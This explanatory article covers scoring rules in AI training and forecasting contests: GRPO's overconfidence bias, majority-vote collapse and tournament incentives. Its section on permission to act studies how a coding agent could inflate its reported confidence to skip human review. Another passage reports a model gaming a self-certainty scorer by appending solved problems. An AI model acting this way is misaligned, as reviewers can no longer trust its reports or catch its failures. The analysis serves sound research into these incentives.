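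Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model's group of forecasts is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The reward is the negative Brier score. The event either happens or doesn't, and all three forecasts are scored against that same outcome.

| Forecast | Reward minus mean, if it happens | Reward minus mean, if it doesn't | Expected value | Expected value after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.063 | +0.137 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
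| 0.7 (honest) | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 0.8 | +0.057 | −0.143 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

Before the division, only the honest forecast has a positive expected value. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.049 if the event happens and 0.114 if it doesn't, so dividing by it enlarges the small gain from overconfidence much more than the large penalty. The forecast of 0.8 then has a much higher expected value than the honest one.

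The problem gets worse as the forecasts become more alike. Suppose they all lie close to r, and one of them is higher than the group's average by a small amount δ. Under the Brier score, its advantage is proportional to 1 − r if the event happens, and its disadvantage is proportional to r if it doesn't. These two factors are what make the score proper. But the spread of rewards in the group is proportional to the same factors, so the division cancels them. What remains is an expected value of

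(2p − 1) · δ/s,

where p is the event's true probability and s is the standard deviation of the forecasts. If p is above one half, the higher forecast wins at every value of r, so training pushes the forecasts towards 1. That is the incentive of absolute error, and the same cancellation happens with the log score.

Bereket and Leskovec found this in two experiments that used the log score as the reward. In the first, a minimal model learned to predict events in 20 categories with known probabilities. GRPO pushed the forecast for every category to 0.99 or 0.01, the highest and lowest available, depending on whether the true probability was above or below one half. The model's ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they left out the division.

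In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. Its ECE on new genes was 0.292 when training divided by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't. Accuracy barely differed in either experiment, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Two other standard algorithms that don't use this division also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

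*AlphaBet* confirmed the effect with a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, under both the Brier and the log score. The division made both scores steadily worse during training, mainly by making forecasts too extreme, while accuracy stayed about the same. The problem is easy to fix by leaving out the division, which *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) does for this reason.

When a model reports confidence in its own answers, some answers in a group can be right and others wrong, and the distortion is clearest in groups where all are right or all are wrong. Wang and colleagues discarded such groups in their runs with the Brier-based reward, as a popular variant of GRPO does to save computation, but this creates another bias. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight will contain only right answers. In the groups that remain, only 82% of the answers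 are right, so reporting 82% now gets the best average Brier score. Wang and colleagues didn't measure this effect, but it may partly explain why their model was underconfident on MATH-500.

### DCPO and the group's average accuracy

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use the group of samples in a different way. Their method, DCPO, gives separate rewards to the words of the answer and to the confidence that follows, so a model has nothing to gain from deliberate errors that make a low confidence correct. The confidence reward is

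−|c − T|, with T = ½ · (group's accuracy) + ½ · (this answer's result),

where c is the stated confidence and each group has eight answers.

If T were only the answer's own result, this would be plain absolute error, which rewards false certainty. Averaging changes this because T can then fall between 0 and 1. If a model had a 70% chance of being right and T were the accuracy of a very large group, T would be 0.7 every time, and the model would score best by honestly reporting 0.7.

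A group of eight comes fairly close to that. Reporting the median of the target still minimizes expected absolute error, and the median number of right answers out of eight is six, so the best report is 75%. For other probabilities, the best report is always within about 8 points of the true one.

DCPO's actual target is halfway between the two and keeps part of the problem. With a very large group of answers, the target for a model with a 70% chance of being right is 0.85 when it is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. The model is right more often than wrong, so its best report is 85%. With eight answers, the best report is 81%. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach leads to honest confidence, but they assume a strictly proper score, and their reward is not one. Squaring the distance would fix this, because the target averages 0.7 in every version.

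Here are their results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward for confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Brier score | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Distance to the answer's own result | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Distance to the group's accuracy | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Distance to the midpoint (DCPO) | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Plain absolute error did as well on ECE as the Brier score. This is unsurprising if a model can mostly tell after its reasoning whether an answer is right, because the honest reports are then close to 0 or 1 anyway, and rounding them adds little calibration error. Ma and colleagues also found that the model trained with the Brier score mostly reported extreme values, which is what GRPO's division would produce. Their comparison may therefore be weak evidence about the proper score itself.

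Wang and colleagues did not find the same accuracy advantage for DCPO over the Brier-based method. In their tests, DCPO scored 64.7% on mathematics and the Brier-based method scored 65.3%. DCPO's ECE was again slightly lower on mathematics, at 0.12 against 0.14, but slightly higher on the other subjects, at 0.32 against 0.31.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that the two halves of DCPO's target should apply to separate confidence statements. A confidence stated before any reasoning, when the model has seen only the problem, should predict the group's accuracy, while one stated after the answer should predict whether that particular answer is right. They train a model to state both, using squared distances and GRPO without the division. On a mathematics test, this gave their 7-billion-parameter model roughly half the ECE of the best single-confidence method.

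The group's accuracy also seems to be a fragile training target. Of the three DCPO versions, the one trained only on group accuracy had the lowest ECE on MATH-500, at 0.038, but by far the highest on the much harder AIME 2025 contest, at 0.433. It may have learned how often it succeeds on familiar kinds of problems, which does little to predict its success on unfamiliar ones.

### What the model learns to report

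Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They measured accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option, and they tested the models on topics left out of training. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

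They then compared the trained confidence with consistency, which is 1 if a model always picks the same option and 0 if it spreads its probability evenly. When a model always picks the same wrong option, its consistency is 1 but its accuracy is 0. On medical topics that it hadn't trained on, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. In arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

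The same pattern appeared on other subjects. Models trained on arithmetic tracked their accuracy on arithmetic but switched to tracking consistency on science and medicine. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns its success rate on familiar kinds of question much as an outside observer could, by seeing how often it is right. Consistency is available for any question, so it carries over to new subjects.

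The study is limited because the models answered without reasoning and the researchers read the trained confidence from a small added component instead of asking for it in words. Models that write a confidence after a long chain of reasoning may rely on other signals.

High confidence in a wrong answer can still be honest. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in a new subject many times each, picks the same option for a given question almost every time, and is right on 80 of them. If it has no way to distinguish the 20 errors, the honest report is 80% on every question, including the ones it gets wrong. Reporting 98% based on consistency alone would be dishonest here, though it would be honest in a subject where such consistent answers are right 98% of the time. A model's reports can therefore stop being honest when the questions change, even if the model and the reward stay the same.

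An evaluator can test for this with labeled questions from the new subject. They fit a simple formula on some of the questions to predict whether an answer is right from the model's stated confidence and consistency. If the formula gets a clearly better Brier score than the stated confidence on the remaining questions, the model's reports were not its best available estimates. If it doesn't, the reports may still leave out information that the formula didn't use.

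## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Calculating accuracy or the Brier score requires known correct answers, which are expensive to collect and may not exist for the hardest problems. Some uncertainty measures avoid this requirement by sampling several answers to the same question and checking how well they agree.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times.

| Answer | Times given |
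|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 4 |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 |
| "Sydney" | 2 |
| "Melbourne" | 1 |

The simplest measure, often called self-consistency, is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Here it is 70%. Entropy also takes account of how the other answers are spread. If a fraction pₖ of the samples give answer k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

The entropy is 0 if all ten samples agree and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all differ. Counting each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.47, which overstates the model's uncertainty because three of the wordings mean the same thing. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, which gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.80. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that researchers form the groups using a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another.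 Two answers belong together if each implies the other.

Other measures need only one answer. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Token-level entropy is the average entropy of these distributions. Self-certainty measures how far they are from giving every token the same probability.

### Why agreement detects errors, and why it is not a scoring rule

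Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues tested it more widely in *Nature* in 2024. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. It works because a model that has learned a fact tends to repeat it, while a model that is guessing can give many different wrong answers. Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently, and so does confidence that has been trained to track consistency.

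None of these measures is a scoring rule, because none of them takes into account whether the answer is correct. If the model had said "Sydney" seven times, "Canberra" twice and "Melbourne" once, its semantic entropy would still be 0.80. If it had said "Sydney" all ten times, its semantic entropy would be 0, the best possible score.

This matters little if nobody trains the model on the measure. But when agreement is the reward, the model earns the most by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to each sample that matches the most common answer and 0 to the rest. Another reward scores each sample by the share of samples with the same meaning. The ten answers above would earn an average of 0.70 under the first reward and 0.54 under the second, while "Sydney" ten times would earn an average of 1 under both.

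### A question at 60% and a question at 30%

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out what the majority-vote reward does in a simple case. A model samples three answers to a question with two possible answers, and each sample has a probability p of being right. A training update then pushes the model towards the right answer by an average amount proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

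With a reward for correct answers, the push would be p(1 − p). Majority voting multiplies this by 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half.

| Chance of being right | Chance that the vote is right | Push with true labels | Push with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | +0.24 | +0.048 |
| 30% | 22% | +0.21 | −0.084 |

If training continues on each question separately, the first chance approaches 100% and the second approaches 0%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the probability of the most common answer approaches 1 if that answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely.

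On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, average accuracy would rise from 45% to 50%. If a share s of the questions are of the first kind, accuracy starts at 0.3 + 0.3s and ends at s, so training raises accuracy only if s is above 3/7, or about 43%. More generally, final accuracy equals the share of questions whose most common answer is right, and training raises accuracy if that share is higher than the initial accuracy.

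The most common answer doesn't have to be a majority. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over seven wrong answers, the right answer is three times as common as any other, and a vote with enough samples will find it. Rewarding agreement does harm when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one.

Agreement can become a less useful measure of confidence even when accuracy rises. In the half-and-half example, suppose a user takes the most common answer and treats the level of agreement as the probability that it is right. Before training, agreement is 60% when that answer is right and 70% when it is wrong, which gives a Brier score of 0.325. After training, agreement is 100% in both cases, and the Brier score worsens to 0.5. The most common answer is right on half the questions both before and after training.

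### Early gains, then the same answer to everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. They sampled 32 answers to each problem and tested the model on three sets of competition problems not used in training. At its best, accuracy was about double the original model's. When the training problems came from the MATH collection or past AIME contests, the result matched that of training with true labels.

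On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, then collapsed while the reward jumped towards its maximum. By update 1,200, the model was answering every problem with some incoherent text and the number 1.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used self-certainty as the only reward. Training on 7,500 MATH problems raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training with true labels. On a programming test, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on the same math problems with true labels lowered it to 8.5%. Self-certainty also separated the trained model's right answers from its wrong ones better than it did for the original model or the model trained with true labels. Long training therefore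 leads to the loss of information in the 60% and 30% example, but a short run may not show it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch* that self-certainty and two entropy rewards improved accuracy only briefly. For most models tested, accuracy rose for about 20 updates, then declined and eventually fell below its starting point. Their breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's answers on MATH-500 shows where the early gain came from.

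| Updates | Right answers | Right and correctly formatted | Wrongly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 260 | 67 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

(The paper gives the last total of right answers as 235, apparently because it swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.) A grader that requires the correct format would mark 28 more answers right after 20 updates, even though the model was solving no more problems than before. Zhang and colleagues link the later decline to a drop in words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. The frequency of these words fell by about half within 40 updates.

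The number of updates before a collapse is hard to compare across these papers because they used different numbers of problems per update. Zhang and colleagues used 128, so their peak came after about 2,600 problems. Shafayat and colleagues used 16, so theirs came after 6,400 to 9,600.

Follow-ups in 2026 found the same pattern more widely. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five different rewards and tuned the settings for each. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The failures differed with the reward:

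- Majority voting and self-certainty led to a gradual decline.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability.
- Rewarding low average entropy led to repetitive text, because repeated tokens are easy to predict.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that of the models they tested, only those specialized in mathematics kept their gains from majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 updates, as it converged towards a single output that maximized agreement. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried, a much worse result than Zhao and colleagues had reported. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that training on programming tasks also brought early gains but later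 reinforced wrong solutions.

### Why different problems end up with one answer

The calculation for a single problem predicts that the model will settle on the most common answer to that problem, which doesn't explain why a model would answer 1 to everything. Ding attributes that behavior to the problems sharing the model's parameters. Some changes to those parameters, such as one that makes the model generally prefer the number 1, affect the answers to all problems at once.

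Suppose the answer 1 happens to win slightly more votes than usual. Training then makes 1 more likely on every problem, so it wins more votes in the next round. This shared preference competes with each problem's tendency to settle on its own answer. With N training problems, each one gets only 1/N of the updates, so individual problems settle more slowly in a larger training set. Updates from every problem add to the shared preference, so its growth rate doesn't depend on N. In Ding's two-answer model, the shared preference can grow only while the problems are undecided, with the chance of either answer between 21% and 79%.

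This fits a result from He and colleagues. With the number of updates fixed at 600, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to higher rewards and worse answers. The result would otherwise be surprising, because more data normally protects against this kind of failure.

Ding also tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory's numerical predictions underestimated collapse in this network, and were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

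### The case for majority voting

The strongest evidence for majority voting also comes from shared parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that an update combines hundreds of problems, and a problem's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the correct votes push the parameters in a common direction and the wrong votes push in unrelated directions, the errors largely cancel.

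In measurements on five models, updates from majority votes pointed, on average, in the same direction as updates from true labels. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. The combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them, although training on those problems separately would have tended to make it less likely.

In this account, the effect of errors depends on whether they have something in common. When Wilson and colleagues flipped about 30% of the true labels at random, the average direction of the update stayed the same, but when they flipped a similar share based on response length, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. They expect majority voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions, where many wrong votes have a common cause. A growing preference for answering 1 would also be a shared error.

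They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates and tested it on MATH-500. The accuracy of a single sampled answer rose by 23.7 percentage points when the reward came from majority votes and by 26.2 when it came from true labels. The accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples rose much less, from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with true labels. So the model trained on majority votes mostly learned to give its existing majority answer more reliably, as the single-question calculation predicts, but some of its majority answers also changed from wrong to right. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that similar individual updates don't guarantee similar results over a long run. In their measurements, the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

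Larger corrections are possible. *TTRL* (2025) applies the majority-vote reward to the test questions themselves, without using their answers. According to Wilson and colleagues, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%.

Some of the gains don't depend on the majority answer being correct. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became fully consistent in its wrong answers, yet improved on two sets of competition problems. Better formatting might explain part of the improvement, as it did for Zhang and colleagues' model.

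### Keeping the gains

The simplest protection is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was also close to its best at that point. They used the labels only to decide when to stop.

They also trained on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Accuracy then kept improving through three passes over the data and reached a level comparable to training with true labels on the full set. This worked even when they identified the easy problems by how often the model's samples agreed, which requires no labels. The result fits the condition above, because the most common answer is more likely to be right on easy problems.

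A third option is to collect the votes once, from the original model, and keep them fixed. The model in training then can't change the target by changing its answers, and Shafayat and colleagues found that training stayed stable with about the same gains. Fixing the scorer instead of the answers is riskier. When Zhao and colleagues used the original model to score self-certainty, the model in training learned to raise its score by appending a second, already solved problem to its response. Its accuracy collapsed after about 100 updates.

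Better preparation can also help. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on more mathematical text, then on worked solutions with detailed reasoning. The resulting model then improved under majority voting, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and using weaker votes to rule out unlikely answers. This would filter out many unreliable votes, but a popular misconception can also produce strong agreement. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that handling the votes more carefully can reduce the effects of sampling noise, but that without outside information there is generally no way to tell that the model's most common answer is wrong.

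## Tournaments and model selection: when only the best score counts

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honestly. But if a contest's only prize goes to the best total score, they have a reason to maximize their chance of finishing first instead, and honest reports may not do that. This problem comes from the prize, whereas FluSight's came from the scoring rule.

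Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, two forecasters both know this, and the lower Brier score wins. If both report 0.6, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one of them reports 0.61, that forecaster scores 0.152 against the other's 0.160 when the event happens, and 0.372 against 0.360 when it doesn't. Exaggerating therefore raises that forecaster's chance of winning to 60% and worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

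A report of 1 would also win 60% of the time. If the rival moves to 0.61 as well, the best reply is anything higher, and this continues until both forecasters report 1, even though both believe the probability is 60%. Neither can then do better, because a lower report wins only when the event doesn't happen.

### Why the middle of the field can't win

On a single event, only the highest and lowest reports can win. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5, and Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is exactly right but cannot win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. She would win half the time if she reported 0 or 1 instead.

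In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler analyzed a milder version, in which two forecasters each care partly about their own proper score and partly about beating the other. They found that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate towards zero or one, so well-calibrated people can look overconfident. A decision maker who understands the incentive can partly undo the exaggeration. But if everyone reports 1, as in the example above, no adjustment can recover the 60%.

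At least one winner has described doing this on purpose. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. In an interview quoted in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), he said he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the highest chance of finishing in the top five.

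Exaggeration doesn't always harm the people who use the forecasts. Averages of many forecasts tend to be too cautious, and Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones. They argue that better ways of combining forecasts already correct for this caution and work well with honest reports.

### Long contests and the forecaster who is ahead

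These incentives can persist even when a contest has many events. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* with an example in which the best forecaster gains by reporting less confidence than they have. Their result contradicts a common assumption among organizers, and the mathematician David Aldous's 2019 claim that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest.'"

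Suppose each event has two possible outcomes, one with a 90% chance. One forecaster knows which outcome is likelier, and the other knows nothing and always reports 50%. If the informed forecaster gives the likelier outcome a probability r, they win when it occurs in more than a fraction (r + 0.5)/2 of the events. That threshold is 70% if they honestly report 0.9, but only 60% if they hedge and report 0.7.

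| Informed forecaster's report | Chance of winning, 10 events | Chance of winning, 30 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (honest) | 95.9% | 99.88% |
| 0.7 (hedged) | 99.3% | 99.999% |

Hedging lowers the expected score but makes it less variable, which protects a lead. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a basketball team that runs down the clock when ahead.

Their theorem covers any number of uninformed rivals. Let h be the report halfway between the informed forecaster's belief and 50%, and m the number of events. If everyone's typical (root-mean-square) misreport is below some ε, the informed forecaster does better by switching to h, provided that m is at least 21, the belief is far enough from 50%, and

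ε < ½ − √(h(1 − h)) − 2/√m.

So no equilibrium exists in which everyone is honest to within ε, however long the contest. For a belief of 0.9, the right-hand side is positive only above about 2,300 events and approaches 0.042 as m grows. (The paper says that 32 events are enough in this case, which doesn't fit the condition it states.)

In a long contest, the best misreport is still far from the forecaster's true belief, but the table shows that the gain from it quickly disappears. A forecaster with even a slight preference for honesty would have no reason to hedge after 30 events. The result refutes the claim that long contests make forecasters truthful, but it gives organizers little reason to worry about a forecaster who is far ahead.

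Monroe and colleagues also prove that when two forecasters are well matched, every report worth making is close to the forecaster's true belief. Each forecaster must believe that their chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%, and must be uncertain enough about the rival's reports and the outcomes. The maximum error is of order m^(−1/4), where m is the number of events, so ten thousand times as many events would shrink this bound tenfold.

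One event can change the difference in total scores by at most 1. If that difference could plausibly fall anywhere in a much wider range, each extra point adds about the same amount to the chance of winning. Maximizing that chance is then nearly the same as maximizing the expected score, which forecasters do under a proper scoring rule by reporting the probabilities they believe.

But a longer contest also makes the better forecaster more likely to win. If one forecaster scores better by an average of 0.01 per event, and the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 per event, the better one has an 80% chance of winning after about 280 events. Beyond that, the theorem no longer applies. With more than two good forecasters, Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return, since each must beat the luckiest of the others. They conjecture that one of the best forecasters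 will usually win anyway.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can make honesty strictly optimal only if it uses chance to pick the winner. Under a deterministic rule, forecasters can choose among infinitely many reports, but the contest has only finitely many possible results, so some dishonest reports must do as well as honest ones.

Their solution for a single event, called ELF, gives forecaster i the prize with probability

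1/n + (1/n) · (Sᵢ − average score of the others),

where n is the number of forecasters and S is 1 minus the Brier score. It adapts a payment rule from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so the best way to raise this probability is to maximize their own expected score. In the opening example, reporting 0.61 lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 49.995%, and reporting 1 lowers it to 42%.

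With a single lottery, the best forecaster usually loses, because their chance of winning among n entrants can't exceed 2/n, or 2% among a hundred. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reporting remains optimal as long as the events are independent and learning about one wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about another. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%.

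Frongillo and colleagues found a method that needs fewer events when there are many entrants. It picks the winner at random, with each forecaster's chance proportional to e^(η · total score), where η is a small constant. Any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is worse for them than some other report, whatever the rivals do. The table uses their formulas to show how many events are enough to pick, with 95% probability, someone whose average squared error against the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best.

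| Way of choosing the winner | 100 forecasters | 10,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best total, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Exponential lottery | 166,000 | 258,000 |
| One lottery per event | 444,000 | 68 million |

These are worst-case guarantees, so real contests may need far fewer events. Still, 0.1 is a generous margin, since someone who says 50% for events with an 80% chance is only 0.09 behind a perfect forecaster. The exponential lottery needs many events because η has to be tiny. With η at 0.0025, a forecaster who leads a rival by an average of 0.1 per event over 1,000 events is only 1.28 times as likely as that rival to win.

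### The best of a hundred model variants

A developer who trains many variants of a model and keeps the one with the best score is also running a contest. Luck can favor overconfident variants even though none of them is using a strategy.

Suppose a developer has 100 variants, each right on 70% of questions, with independent errors. Fifty always report a confidence of 0.7, and the other fifty always report 0.8. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22, and lower is better, so the calibrated variants are better on average. But getting a question right rather than wrong improves the Brier score on that question by 0.4 at a confidence of 0.7 and by 0.6 at 0.8. The overconfident variants' scores therefore vary 1.5 times as much, and in a large group one of them can get the best score by luck.

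| | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| An overconfident variant beats an honest one, head to head | 38% | 17% |
| The best of all 100 variants is overconfident | 76% | 22% |

On the shorter test, an overconfident variant usually loses to an honest one, but the variant with the best score of all is overconfident about three times in four. The winning score is typically about 0.16, although no variant has an expected score better than 0.21. On new questions, the winner will probably score 0.21 or 0.22. With 10,000 questions, the winner is almost always honest.

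Real variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, which weakens the effect. If all 100 variants gave identical answers, the overconfident ones would win only when accuracy on the test happened to exceed 75%, which would occur about 11% of the time with 100 questions. On a leaderboard open to many different systems, errors are closer to independent.

### How FutureEval ranks its entrants

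In *FutureEval*, a benchmark run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, developers enter AI bots that predict real events. Metaculus holds three main tournaments a year, each with 300 to 500 questions and $50,000 in prizes, and two-week contests with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a bot's peer score on a question as 100 times the average difference between its log score and each other entrant's. If a bot gave 80% to what happened and all the others gave 70%, it scores 100 · ln(0.8/0.7), or 13.4. The sum of these scores determines a bot's rank. Its share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, but a bot with a negative sum gets nothing.

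Squaring rewards risk to some extent. If T is a bot's total, then

E[T²] = (E[T])² + variance of T,

so a bot can raise its expected prize by making its score more variable. How much this matters depends on how well the bot is doing otherwise. Suppose it believes an event has an 80% chance and the others all say 70%. If it expects 5,400 points from the other questions, its best report is 80.2%. If it expects 500, as a reasonably good bot might in a two-week contest, its best report is about 82%. (This ignores the bot's small effect on the total pool.) A bot that expects a total of zero can win money only by luck, so it has the most to gain from gambling.

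Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. That description is fair for strong bots in the main tournaments, as long as their developers care about the money. A developer who mainly wants to advertise first place still has the same incentives as in a tournament with a single prize.

Luck also affects the ranking. In the spring 2026 tournament, which Metaculus analyzed, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions. GreeneiBot2 came first with an average of 18.9 points per question (95% interval 15.2 to 22.6), and Preseen-Atlas came second with 18.3 (13.5 to 23.0). Even the tenth-placed bot, which averaged 13.9, had an interval that overlapped with the winner's. The tournament gives good evidence that these bots were better than the average entrant, but very little evidence about which of the top few was best.

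Metaculus ranks bots by total score instead of average score, partly to limit the effect of luck on small samples. One bot that answered only 51 questions finished 41st, though its average would have placed it in the top five. To compare bots with professional forecasters, Metaculus picked the ten bots with the best results on questions the professionals did not answer, then scored both teams on 99 other questions. The luck that helped a bot get selected therefore didn't count towards its team's result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the next tournament drew 274 bots, which makes a lucky individual winner more likely.

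### When high confidence earns permission to act

Like a contest prize, permission to act without review can add a reward on top of a proper score. Suppose a coding agent reports its confidence in each change, and a person reviews every change rated below 90%. If training rewards the agent for finishing work without review as well as for its proper score, that creates an incentive to report 90% when its actual estimate is 85%.

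In the model of Lovén and colleagues, the agent's payoff is

−w_C · (r − p)² + w_A · q(r) · R.

Here r is the reported confidence, p is the true chance of success, q(r) is the chance of approval, and R is the reward for the task, between 0 and 1. The weights w_C and w_A set the importance of calibration and of acting alone. If the reviewer approves everything at or above a threshold t, an agent with p below t should report exactly t whenever

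w_A · R > w_C · (t − p)².

With a threshold of 0.9 and an approval reward worth 1% of the calibration weight, the agent reports 0.9 whenever the chance is between 0.8 and 0.9, and reports honestly below 0.8. If the reward and the weight are equal, it reports 0.9 for everything below the threshold.

The "trilemma" is that if some of the most useful actions have a chance of success below the approval threshold, an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success and get approval. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The review is meant to deny an honest agent automatic approval for risky actions, so giving up full autonomy may do little harm. The more serious concern is the incentive to inflate the reported chance of success.

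That incentive depends on the assumption that approval never hurts the agent, since R can't be negative. Suppose instead that an unreviewed success earns 1 and an unreviewed failure loses t/(1 − t), the penalty that sets an answering threshold in a question-answering test. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9. An agent with a 70% chance of success then expects 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 from acting alone, so approval would hurt it. Adding this payoff to the Brier score keeps honesty strictly optimal, but it is hard to detect failures that nobody reviewed and to assign them the right penalty.

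The result also requires each report to match the chance of success on that particular task. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not hold under ordinary calibration. If an agent has a 99% chance of success on half its tasks and an 85% chance on the other half, it can report the average of 92% every time, appear perfectly calibrated and get approval for every task.

The argument also assumes that the agent knows more about its chances than the reviewer does and that some tasks fall below the threshold. Both assumptions seem reasonable. A language model may have only a rough estimate of its chances, but it has the same incentive to inflate that estimate. The amount of inflation depends on the shape of the approval rule, and is small wherever a slightly higher report barely changes the chance of approval.

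Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions by generating several responses to each task and keeping the highest-scoring one. The predictions held in three families of open models, which shows that selection alone can produce the inflation. The tests do not show how often developers reward agents for avoiding review.

Inflation takes many observations to detect. By their formula, about 600 tasks with the same reported confidence are enough to identify a 10-point exaggeration with error rates of at most 5%, and a 5-point exaggeration takes about 2,400. One remedy they propose is to separate the roles, for example by having a second model that gains nothing from approval estimate the chance of success.

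### What the repairs cost

The simplest fix for a contest is to pay everyone in proportion to a proper score, but Witkowski and colleagues note that a single large prize attracts more attention, and that paying many people costs more and can raise legal problems. Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, says Metaculus rejected proportional prizes because everyone would have received a very small share. When Metaculus applied the squared rule to past tournaments, the winner received 21% of the money on average and the top ten received 73%. The previous rule had given the winner 41%.

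Forecasters who receive proportional payments also have less reason to hide what they know. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that prizes for the top few places discourage people from sharing information, because it could help their rivals.

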